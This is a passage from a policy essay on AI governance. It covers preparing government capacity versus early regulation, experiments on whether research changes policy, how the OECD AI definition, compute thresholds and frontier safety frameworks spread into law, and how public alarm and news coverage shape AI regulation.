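The episode looks much like what Anthropic had predicted, but it is only one case and may have another explanation. The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with the company since at least March, and some observers saw the order as retaliation. A better process might not restrain officials who want to punish a company, but it would at least require them to put their reasons in writing.

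### Powers used too soon, or never

The most familiar objection to Winter and Bullock's plan, which they call "giving the government a hammer", is that regulators with new powers may start to see problems everywhere. They answer that elected politicians can supervise the regulators, and that gathering information and hiring experts give an agency little power to abuse. They leave out wider emergency powers because they think a government could turn them against its opponents.

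Critics can also point to the executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release, which President Trump signed in June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but by the end of the month Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a licensing regime in practice, with requirements that nobody knew, including the administration. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also concludes that the order lays the groundwork for mandatory rules, but welcomes this because the government would gain a way to measure dangerous capabilities. In August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it, according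 to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary testing programme can turn into something more. It is weaker evidence that preparation caused the shutdown of Fable, because the Commerce Department relied on export-control powers from 2018. A government without suitable powers may use unsuitable ones. The case also exposes a gap in the argument for capacity, because expertise helps only if officials have to consult it. The department already housed CAISI, which by July had conducted more than 40 evaluations and had a testing agreement with Anthropic, yet Rasser finds no sign of independent validation before the order.

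In the numerical example, preparing can still be the best option even if it sometimes leads a government to impose a permanent rule on a harmless technology. It is better than a permanent early rule as long as this happens less than 30 percent of the time, and better than waiting unprepared up to about 71 percent.

A government could also make the opposite mistake and prepare without ever acting. A commentary from LawAI criticizes writers who agree that catastrophic AI risks call for targeted rules but oppose every bill that contains them. Those bills may all have been flawed, but waiting for a flawless one means waiting indefinitely. Winter and Bullock would regulate "when and if" the need becomes clear, and they concede that people will disagree about when that is. They favor rules that take effect only after a specified event, but they don't name the event that should end the preparation.

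People already draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Winter and Bullock cite Mythos Preview as a reason to protect whistleblowers, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites it as proof that preparation alone is no longer enough. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the company had earlier favoured measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and government power to block their release. Anthropic again has an interest, since large companies can afford such testing more easily than small ones. But the strategy is meant to allow such changes of position, and this one followed a specific discovery.

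### Is preparation already regulation?

A company that must file reports, submit to audits and protect whistleblowers may reasonably feel that the government already regulates it. Winter and Bullock accept that badly designed reporting duties could become a burden. Their plan would be more accurately described, in Casper and colleagues' terms, as early process rules and late substantive rules.

A mistake does less harm in a registration requirement than in a ban. Computing power is a poor measure of a model's danger, but Casper and colleagues defend using it to decide which developers must register a model, because an error only means some unnecessary paperwork. The same error in a rule that banned models could keep a useful product off the market.

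Record-keeping duties can also change what companies do. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to write down possible dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. Such a duty would remove that option, and Casper and colleagues want courts to compare developers' records so that a careless company would stand out. They consider this pressure a benefit, but it also means critics are right to count reporting duties as regulation, even if they are wrong to oppose them. The large developers seem to find such duties tolerable. When the Biden administration consulted on its reporting rule, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but didn't oppose the idea.

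In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) makes another appeal to companies' self-interest, arguing that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly.

Preparation can also become an excuse for delay, especially when nobody can tell whether it is finished. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy that set four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and a "blueprint" of possible responses. They argue that the proposal was so vague that existing reports could already count as meeting some of the milestones, while anyone who wanted to delay could say that the work was incomplete.

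Most of Winter and Bullock's measures are easier to check, and the American record on them is poor so far. Rasser reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while by one estimate it needs $84 million a year. Its British counterpart spends roughly ten times as much. After several failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reports and a government able to respond "before the next major incident".

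## Whether early research has reached AI law

The case for early governance research depends on lawmakers using it. Brundage and Bryson already had an example of research that officials seem to have ignored, the Human Genome Project's studies of its own ethical and legal implications. Such influence is hard to detect because a minister who has read the research may pass the same law as one who hasn't. Experiments can detect it by giving research to some officials and not to others, but so far they have mostly dealt with much more modest policies than AI regulation.

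### Mayors, letters and nudges

In late 2016, newly elected Brazilian mayors met in Brasília for training. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used the meeting to test whether research findings change what governments do. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented results from several studies, including one in Peru in which a simple reminder raised compliance by 10 percent. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

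About 32 percent of the uninvited municipalities adopted the policy, and attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came, and they tended to be younger and better educated, so comparing them directly with the other mayors would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for those who stayed away. An effect of 10.3 points on the mayors who attended implies a gap of only about 4 points between the two groups. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

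In a separate experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets to see the result of a real study, and were willing to pay about $36 on average. After seeing a result, they moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards it, so an official who guessed 9 and then read a study that found 3 would typically settle on about 7. About a quarter didn't change their guess at all. Large studies changed more minds than small ones. Officials gave studies from Jamaica or Colombia no more weight than American ones, so they didn't insist on evidence from places like their own. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes countries will learn from each other's AI rules.

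Reminder letters are an easy case, though, because they are cheap and uncontroversial, and researchers had already tested them many times. Most AI governance proposals are expensive for somebody, and almost none has been through a trial. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation from a trusted organisation would have worked as well without the evidence.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied whether governments adopt the changes they test. Between 2015 and 2019, a behavioural science team helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff helped design the changes and cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand. The cities still adopted the changes after only 27 percent of the trials.

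| Kind of trial | Share of ideas adopted |
|---|---|
| The idea made things worse | 25% |
| It helped, but not significantly | 25% |
| It helped significantly | 30% |
| It required a new letter or email | 12% (6 of 52) |
| It changed a letter or email the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 38 percent of the ideas with the largest effects and 17 percent of those with the smallest, but with so few trials this could be chance. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher when the city already sent the letter before the trial. Researchers and behavioural science staff who were asked to predict this difference expected 11 points. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. They attribute it mainly to inertia.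 If a city already sends a letter every month, someone only has to change the words, whereas a letter created for the trial usually stopped because nobody decided to keep sending it.

If the cities had adopted every idea that worked, they would have improved the outcomes they cared about by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 0.9. City employees said that attention from their leaders would help most, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

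*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a trial that randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices either to a programme connecting them with researchers or to no such support. A trial like this can show whether bills cite more research, but legislators may cite research only to justify decisions they have already made.

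Once a parliament has decided to pass a bill, the drafters need a definition, a threshold and a list of duties, and will be glad if someone has prepared them. In this respect the bill is a bit like a letter that a city already sends, though parliaments have lobbyists and elections to think about. The comparison suggests that early research should affect the wording of laws that were coming anyway much more than the decision to legislate. The AI cases mostly fit this pattern.

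### A definition that travelled

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's member countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI, together with a definition of an AI system. Neither was binding, but the definition became the most successful piece of early AI governance work, at least if success means being used in laws written by others.

The main versions of the definition differ in a few places.

| Text | Objectives | Lists "content" as an output | System "infers" from input | Environments |
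|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | Human-defined | No | No | Real or virtual |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Human-defined | Yes | No | Those the system interacts with |
| European Parliament, June 2023 | Explicit or implicit | No | No | Physical or virtual |
| OECD, November 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | Physical or virtual |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | Physical or virtual |
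| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | Physical or virtual |

The evidence of influence is unusually direct in this case because the drafters explained their choices. *Recital 12* in the AI Act's preamble says the definition should follow the work of international organisations to "facilitate international convergence". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, was more explicit about its treaty on AI and human rights. Its official commentary says the drafters took their definition from the OECD's revision of 8 November 2023, partly for its quality and partly to harmonise terminology around the world (Council of Europe, 2024).

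But the OECD was also following the EU. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, compares the European Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 with the OECD's revision five months later. Parliament's text already included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", and the OECD then adopted both. The Commission had listed "content" as early as 2021. The OECD said that it wanted to align its definition with lawmaking in the EU and Japan, and that doing so would reinforce its own "foundational position" in AI governance. So the definition was at least partly negotiated between two institutions, and computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley supplied reasons for the wording. Halliday and Shaffer's cycle of national and international lawmaking describes this process better than a simple sequence from research to law.

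The definition did make laws more alike. The EU's final wording, published by the European Commission as *Article 3*, is nearly the same as the OECD's. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary on the treaty, finds that the treaty's definition also matches the OECD's. California's statutory definition also refers to a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A company can therefore use much the same test under EU and California law to decide whether its product counts as AI.

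That is useful but limited, because the laws attach very different duties to the same definition. Under the Council of Europe treaty, for example, parties must "adopt or maintain" measures against AI's risks, but according to its commentary they may do so through existing laws, administrative steps or even non-binding guidance. Two countries could therefore ratify it and share a definition but otherwise regulate AI in entirely different ways.

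Whether the definition still works well depends on which version a legislature copied. The 2019 text didn't mention generated text or images, and its reference to "human-defined" objectives fitted badly with language models, which acquire their objectives partly by imitating human writing. The OECD later added "content" to the definition, though it maintained that content was technically covered already, as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. Because the definition was soft law, the OECD could revise it without waiting for its five-year review. Legislatures that had copied the old text couldn't update it so easily. The US Congress had written the 2019 wording into a federal statute at the start of 2021, and the statute didn't change when the OECD's definition did. Early agreement had given the United States and its allies a common definition, but lock-in then left them with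 slightly different ones.

The wording of the definition has also needed interpretation. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Commission issued guidelines on it in February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force.

The influence of the OECD's AI principles is harder to trace. In *Accountability in AI*, Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) contrast them with the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which preceded the EU's data protection directive by 15 years. The Commission proposed its AI law only two years after the AI principles. Comparing a proposal with a finished directive exaggerates the difference, but even the finished AI Act came only five years after the principles. Percy and colleagues worry that such speed leaves alternatives to regulation unexamined. It also makes the principles' contribution doubtful. Researchers had found more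 than 100 sets of AI principles by late 2020, many of them overlapping, so drafters could have taken transparency and fairness from dozens of others without ever seeing the OECD's.

### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, which is enormous. People working on AI governance took an interest in it because more compute has generally produced more capable models, and because a government can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. The chips used for training are also expensive, physical and made by very few companies. Tim Hwang wrote about governing AI through hardware in 2018, when hardly any legislators had heard of the idea.

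In July 2023 a group led by Markus Anderljung published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which discussed how a law might identify the most powerful models. As an example of a simple rule, it suggested covering any foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models above the same threshold. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

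The number alone is weak evidence, since 10²⁶ is round and was a little above the compute used to train the largest models of the day. Better evidence came in December 2023, when Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, whose worries about premature regulation the previous chapter described. Researchers do seem to have caused this rule, though by helping to write it and not just by publishing papers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known academic account of the idea, appeared in February 2024, too late to have influenced the order.

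The EU's negotiators agreed on a compute threshold in December 2023, but set it at 10²⁵. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Because of the research, the EU and the United States use the same unit, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten and crossing them has very different consequences.

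As a rule of thumb, training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none of the American ones.

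President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, kept its figure of 10²⁶. South Korea chose the same figure for the safety duties in its AI law. Legislators seem to have treated it as the obvious default, which suggests that an early number can spread because it is familiar, as the targets and timetables of the ozone treaty did.

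The compute threshold hasn't aged very well. The same rule of thumb puts the base model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is below both the EU and the American lines, though the model built on it competed with the best in the world in early 2025. Developers have also learned to make models more capable by letting them reason for longer when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Meanwhile, falling costs are bringing a growing number of ordinary models above 10²⁵. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds as governments were using them were shortsighted and likely to fail.

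This criticism is right about the numbers, but the harm depends on how a government uses them. Casper and colleagues' defence of using compute to trigger paperwork still seems reasonable. The laws also allow some correction. The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. California's threshold is harder to change because the legislature has to enact the updates that the state's technology department must recommend each year from 2027.

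### From company policies to statutes

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what level would worry it, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The idea came from researchers inside and outside the companies. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. That September, the evaluation group now called METR argued for "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own.

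At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. The promise had no legal force, but it gave governments a common description of what a responsible developer did, which lawmakers in the EU and California soon used. The EU code of practice, which DLA Piper dates to 10 July 2025, offers developers of the most powerful models a way to comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must write a framework, define levels of risk, say which risks they would accept, and report to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

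The EU code is linked to the research through the people who drafted it. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Anderljung and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In California, Newsom vetoed the earlier safety bill and then commissioned a report from a group of academics. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, and the governor's office presented SB 53 as a response to their report.

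Companies also helped shape the law. By 2025 the largest developers already had frameworks, so a law requiring frameworks met less resistance than a licensing requirement would have. Researchers may have persuaded the companies, which then persuaded legislators by example. That would still count as influence, but the version of the idea that reached the statute would have been one the industry could accept.

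This is probably the best of the three cases for convergence in substance. The code and SB 53 both call for a written plan, tests for catastrophic dangers and reports of serious incidents, and a company can reuse much of one document for both. But the EU code deals mainly with what companies give the AI Office, while SB 53 requires them to publish the framework, with some redactions.

It is too early to judge whether the frameworks have proved a good approach, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. They have an advantage over a compute threshold, since a company can extend its framework to cover a new danger without waiting for a legislature, but this flexibility also lets the company weaken it. Amodei, whose company wrote the first framework, no longer thinks that publishing frameworks is enough.

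### What early cooperation has produced

Governments have held several international summits on AI but have agreed to little that is binding. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the summit resembled a trade show. India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit.

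Britain and the United States founded government institutes to test AI models around the time of Bletchley, and other countries copied them. In November 2024 ten members formed an international network, which has run joint testing exercises. Within a year or so, the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and the network did too in December 2025. The new names don't necessarily mean different work, since the American institute has gone on evaluating models, as the previous chapter showed. But the institutes only test and advise, so they can't make countries' rules consistent, and their governments haven't asked them to.

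The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit may be the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report deliberately recommends no policies. The project resembles the panel that Canada and France wanted in 2018, but governments created it as a one-off project of the summits, without a permanent institution to run it.

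In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a more permanent arrangement, consisting of a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over US objections. The panel can describe evidence but can't prescribe rules, so it does much the same job as the International AI Safety Report for a far larger group of countries.

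The one binding agreement is the Council of Europe's, which developed in a fairly orderly way from study to treaty. An expert committee published possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021, governments then ordered negotiations, and ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part as observers, as did 68 representatives of industry and civil society. The official commentary lists the OECD principles among the texts that negotiators took into account, and cites the Bletchley Declaration as an inspiration. So at least some early soft law influenced hard law, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith had hoped.

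Countries have been slower to join. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, two years after its adoption. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Japan, Israel and Iceland among the signatories that have not ratified it. The treaty leaves its parties so much freedom that ratification would not change many national laws.

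Chesterman fairly describes the international response as "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding". But judging early cooperation only by treaties overlooks the Seoul commitments, which shaped law more than any of the declarations did. They were narrow, they committed companies to something a few were already doing, and legislators would soon need them.

### Would officials have done the same anyway?

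A sceptic can explain the similarities between the papers and the laws without giving research much credit. Any law on AI has to define AI, and one aimed at the most powerful models has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have long asked risky industries, from nuclear power to banking, to write safety plans. Papers and laws might resemble each other because both responded to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which alarmed governments and researchers alike. Researchers also have a reason to overstate their influence.

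This explanation accounts well for the decision to regulate and the general shape of the rules, but less well for details that the problem didn't dictate. Suppose an observer starts out 50 percent confident that researchers influenced a particular rule. The probability that the law would require a safety plan might be 0.9 if they did and 0.7 if officials worked alone, so finding that requirement raises the estimate only to 56 percent. A threshold of exactly 10²⁶ operations is stronger evidence. If its probability was 0.8 with influence and 0.1 without, finding it raises the estimate from 50 to 89 percent. These probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks any sensible official would have picked 10²⁶ will get a lower estimate, but the example shows why an unusual detail is better evidence of influence than a requirement officials would probably have chosen anyway.

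China offers a rough comparison. Its 2023 rules for generative AI covered the same technology without a compute threshold, which suggests that the idea wasn't inevitable. But Chinese regulators were mainly concerned with what chatbots told the public, and a compute threshold would have been little use for that, whatever research they had read.

Drafting records, such as successive versions of a bill and officials' notes, would be better evidence. A briefing probably mattered if a number or phrase first appears in the bill just after it and officials' earlier notes contain a different plan, but not if those notes already contain the same plan. The records would also show what officials considered and rejected, which is useful because research that stops a bad rule doesn't show up in the enacted law.

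The most convincing test would copy the Brazilian experiment. Many American state legislatures will consider AI bills over the next few years. Researchers could offer briefings on a topic such as incident reporting to a random half of the legislators on the relevant committees, then compare the bills that each half introduces. Some briefings would contain only the recommendation, so that researchers could separate the effect of evidence from the effect of advice, which Hjort and colleagues couldn't do. Legislators talk to each other, so some of what the briefings said would reach the other half, and the trial wouldn't show whether research affects treaties. It would still be a fairly cheap way to find out whether research changes more than the wording of bills.

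## How public attention and exaggerated news coverage affect regulation

Publicity may matter more to AI law than any briefing, because legislators can ignore research more easily than angry voters. Critics of AI warnings fear that journalists will exaggerate the dangers and alarm readers, and that politicians will then rush to show they are doing something and pass rules that are badly aimed or needlessly strict. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that overblown media portrayals could lead to premature regulation.

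People who welcome the publicity agree that it can prompt legislators to act, but think the result can be good. Most problems never get much of a legislature's time, however good the research on them is. A burst of attention can end years of inaction, and if somebody has a workable rule ready, legislators may pass it. The effect of public alarm therefore depends partly on whether the danger is real and which proposals legislators have in front of them when they decide to act.

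### How alarm feeds on itself

The usual theory behind the concern comes from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. When someone voices a fear in public, other people think of it more easily, find it more plausible and repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

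Public attention and exaggerated news coverage affect regulation through two motives. People who know little about a risk reasonably rely on what others seem to believe. People also say what they expect others to approve of. A legislator who privately doubts that a chatbot is dangerous might still vote to restrict it, to avoid becoming known as the person who defended it.

Economists have modelled the first motive, and a small example shows how little evidence a consensus may rest on. Suppose the people of a town speak in turn about whether a factory is dangerous. Each has made one observation, which is right 70 percent of the time, and trusts it when the other evidence is evenly balanced. The factory is safe. If the first two speakers both call it dangerous, the third has two observations against one and sensibly agrees with them, even if her own observation suggested otherwise. Everyone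 after her does the same, so fifty people may agree because of two mistaken observations. With these numbers, a large town settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time, and the same would be true if the factory were dangerous.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start cascades "availability entrepreneurs" and find them in government, business, the media and charities. For example, companies that want to limit lawsuits publicise enormous damages awards, and environmental groups publicise disasters. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Their theory explains how a belief spreads but does not establish whether it is true.

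The theory of availability cascades applies as well to fear of AI as to enthusiasm about it, which investors have an interest in spreading. This is easy to forget when people use the theory in arguments about AI. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls it the most important idea he has found in 20 years, and introduces it with a quotation about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Andreessen also gave $25 million to a network of political groups that wants one federal AI law to override state laws.

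Correcting an exaggerated risk may not calm people who already picture it vividly. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment on arsenic in drinking water. People given a vivid description of the resulting cancer would pay about the same to remove the risk even if it was ten times larger or smaller. If people react to AI in this way, telling them that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent instead of 10 might change few minds. But the experiment didn't involve AI, and a technology people use every day is rather different from a water supply.

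### The dispute over Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, among their examples of costly mistakes. A chemical company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste there by 1953, and in the 1970s chemicals began to seep into basements. Residents organised, national news coverage followed, and the authorities eventually moved about 900 families. In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which taxed chemical and oil companies to pay for cleaning up waste sites across the country.

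Sunstein thinks American regulation has poor priorities because it follows public pressure. The psychologist Paul Slovic has more sympathy for the public, according to LitCharts's guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Slovic thinks ordinary people care about things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether the victims chose the risk, and that experts make their own value judgement when they decide what to count. Sunstein replied to Slovic in a review essay, *The Laws of Fear* (2001), which concluded that sensible law will follow statistics rather than ordinary people's judgements.

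Later research on Superfund gives each of them some support. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi found in the 1990s that the most effective 5 percent of spending accounted for nearly all the cancer cases the cleanups would prevent. The rest looks like the wasteful spending Sunstein had in mind. But in 2011 Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that cleaning up a site reduced birth defects among babies born nearby by 20 to 25 percent. Analysts who counted only cancers had missed this benefit. The public seems to have been too worried about cancer but right that living near the sites was harmful.

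Sunstein's advice is also harder to follow for AI. Officials have statistics on some of AI's harms, such as wrong answers from medical software, but none on catastrophes that have never happened. Applying his advice to those catastrophes would mean demanding proof, which Casper and colleagues criticise.

### AI in the news

The best-known study of AI coverage found that it mainly exaggerated the technology's benefits, not its dangers. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Nielsen and their colleague Philip Howard analysed eight months of reporting in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). About a third of the sources came from industry, six times as many as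 from government and nearly twice as many as from universities. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

Coverage like this is more likely to delay regulation than to speed it up. Brennen and colleagues thought it made AI look like a private commercial matter and played down what governments could do about it. They also found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination and privacy.

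The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought much more news coverage of AI, some of it alarming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) write in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that alarmist stories often discuss human extinction, citing an analysis of British headlines from 2023. But the overall tone seems to have stayed favourable. In 2024, Lu Xian, Libby Hemphill and colleagues used software to classify the sentiment of 24,827 news articles from around the world, published between January 2018 and November 2023. Most were neutral or positive. Articles about business were the most favourable, and those about regulation and security were neutral to negative. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also describes coverage as led by industry and generally positive.

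These figures make it unlikely that early news about AI consisted mainly of scare stories. A member of parliament who read the papers would have seen many more reports of product launches than predictions of doom. The figures don't measure exaggeration directly, because both gloomy and cheerful articles can be accurate. Measuring it would require comparing an article's claims with the study or announcement it reports. The figures also predate 2026, when AI became a major subject of American election campaigns.

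### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics object mainly to alarm about the wrong AI risks. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present, and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a milder view from a committee of the British House of Lords, which called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but would not rule out a catastrophe.

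Hoes and Gilardi tested whether readers are distracted in this way. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that stylistic differences wouldn't affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

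The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
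| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, participants also answered this question on a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points and no longer significant after the correction. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

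One result does fit the critics' view. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42, which only just missed significance after the correction. The effect didn't recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. Still, the study's failure to find distraction doesn't prove there is none. The study also measured how five headlines affected people who answered immediately, and years of coverage may have a different effect.

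A more serious limitation is that government attention is scarcer than readers' concern. A person can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee can't spend the same hearing time on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

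*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the common criticism that talk of extinction fed the hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that rapid investment then made more people worry about extinction. Lawmakers have addressed both present harms and larger risks in a single statute, since the EU's AI Act covers discriminatory systems as well as systemic risks. But present harms may still have received less attention than they would have without the talk of extinction.

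### Stories and statistics in legislators' inboxes

If alarm drives lawmaking, legislators should respond more to vivid stories than to dry facts. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to test this by emailing more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control emails only described the organisation. According to The Living Library, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers then counted how many recipients clicked on the links and how many registered for or attended a webinar.

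Emails with expert information got 28 percent more engagement than the control emails, and emails with stories got 34 percent more. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective. An ethical framing also worked as well as one about economic and technological competition.

This suggests that legislators pay attention to experts, but it doesn't show whether they can recognise a misleading story. The Williams story was true, and nobody sent out an exaggerated one for comparison. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more to both kinds of email, which makes legislators easier to inform and to mislead in the early years. Clicking on a link also doesn't mean that a legislator will vote for a bill, just as testing an idea didn't mean that a city would adopt it.

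News coverage may influence politicians mainly because they take it as a sign of what voters want. In *Which information do politicians pay attention to*, researchers emailed candidates about four weeks before an election and offered them a report on either climate change or public schools. The kind of information emphasized in the emails varied at random. According to a summary by PoliSciData, candidates showed less interest when the emphasis was on news coverage or a rival party's attention than when it was on statistics or public opinion. Candidates have unusual reasons to care about public opinion so close to an election, so officials who have just won might respond differently.

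The public seems to influence some parts of the debate more than others. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied how American policymakers and the public discussed AI, and found that public discussion shaped policymakers' attention only when it was about economics, not ethics. Two years later, American voters started talking about the economics of AI, mostly in connection with their electricity bills.

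### What alarmed voters in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too quickly", as did 54 percent of Republicans.

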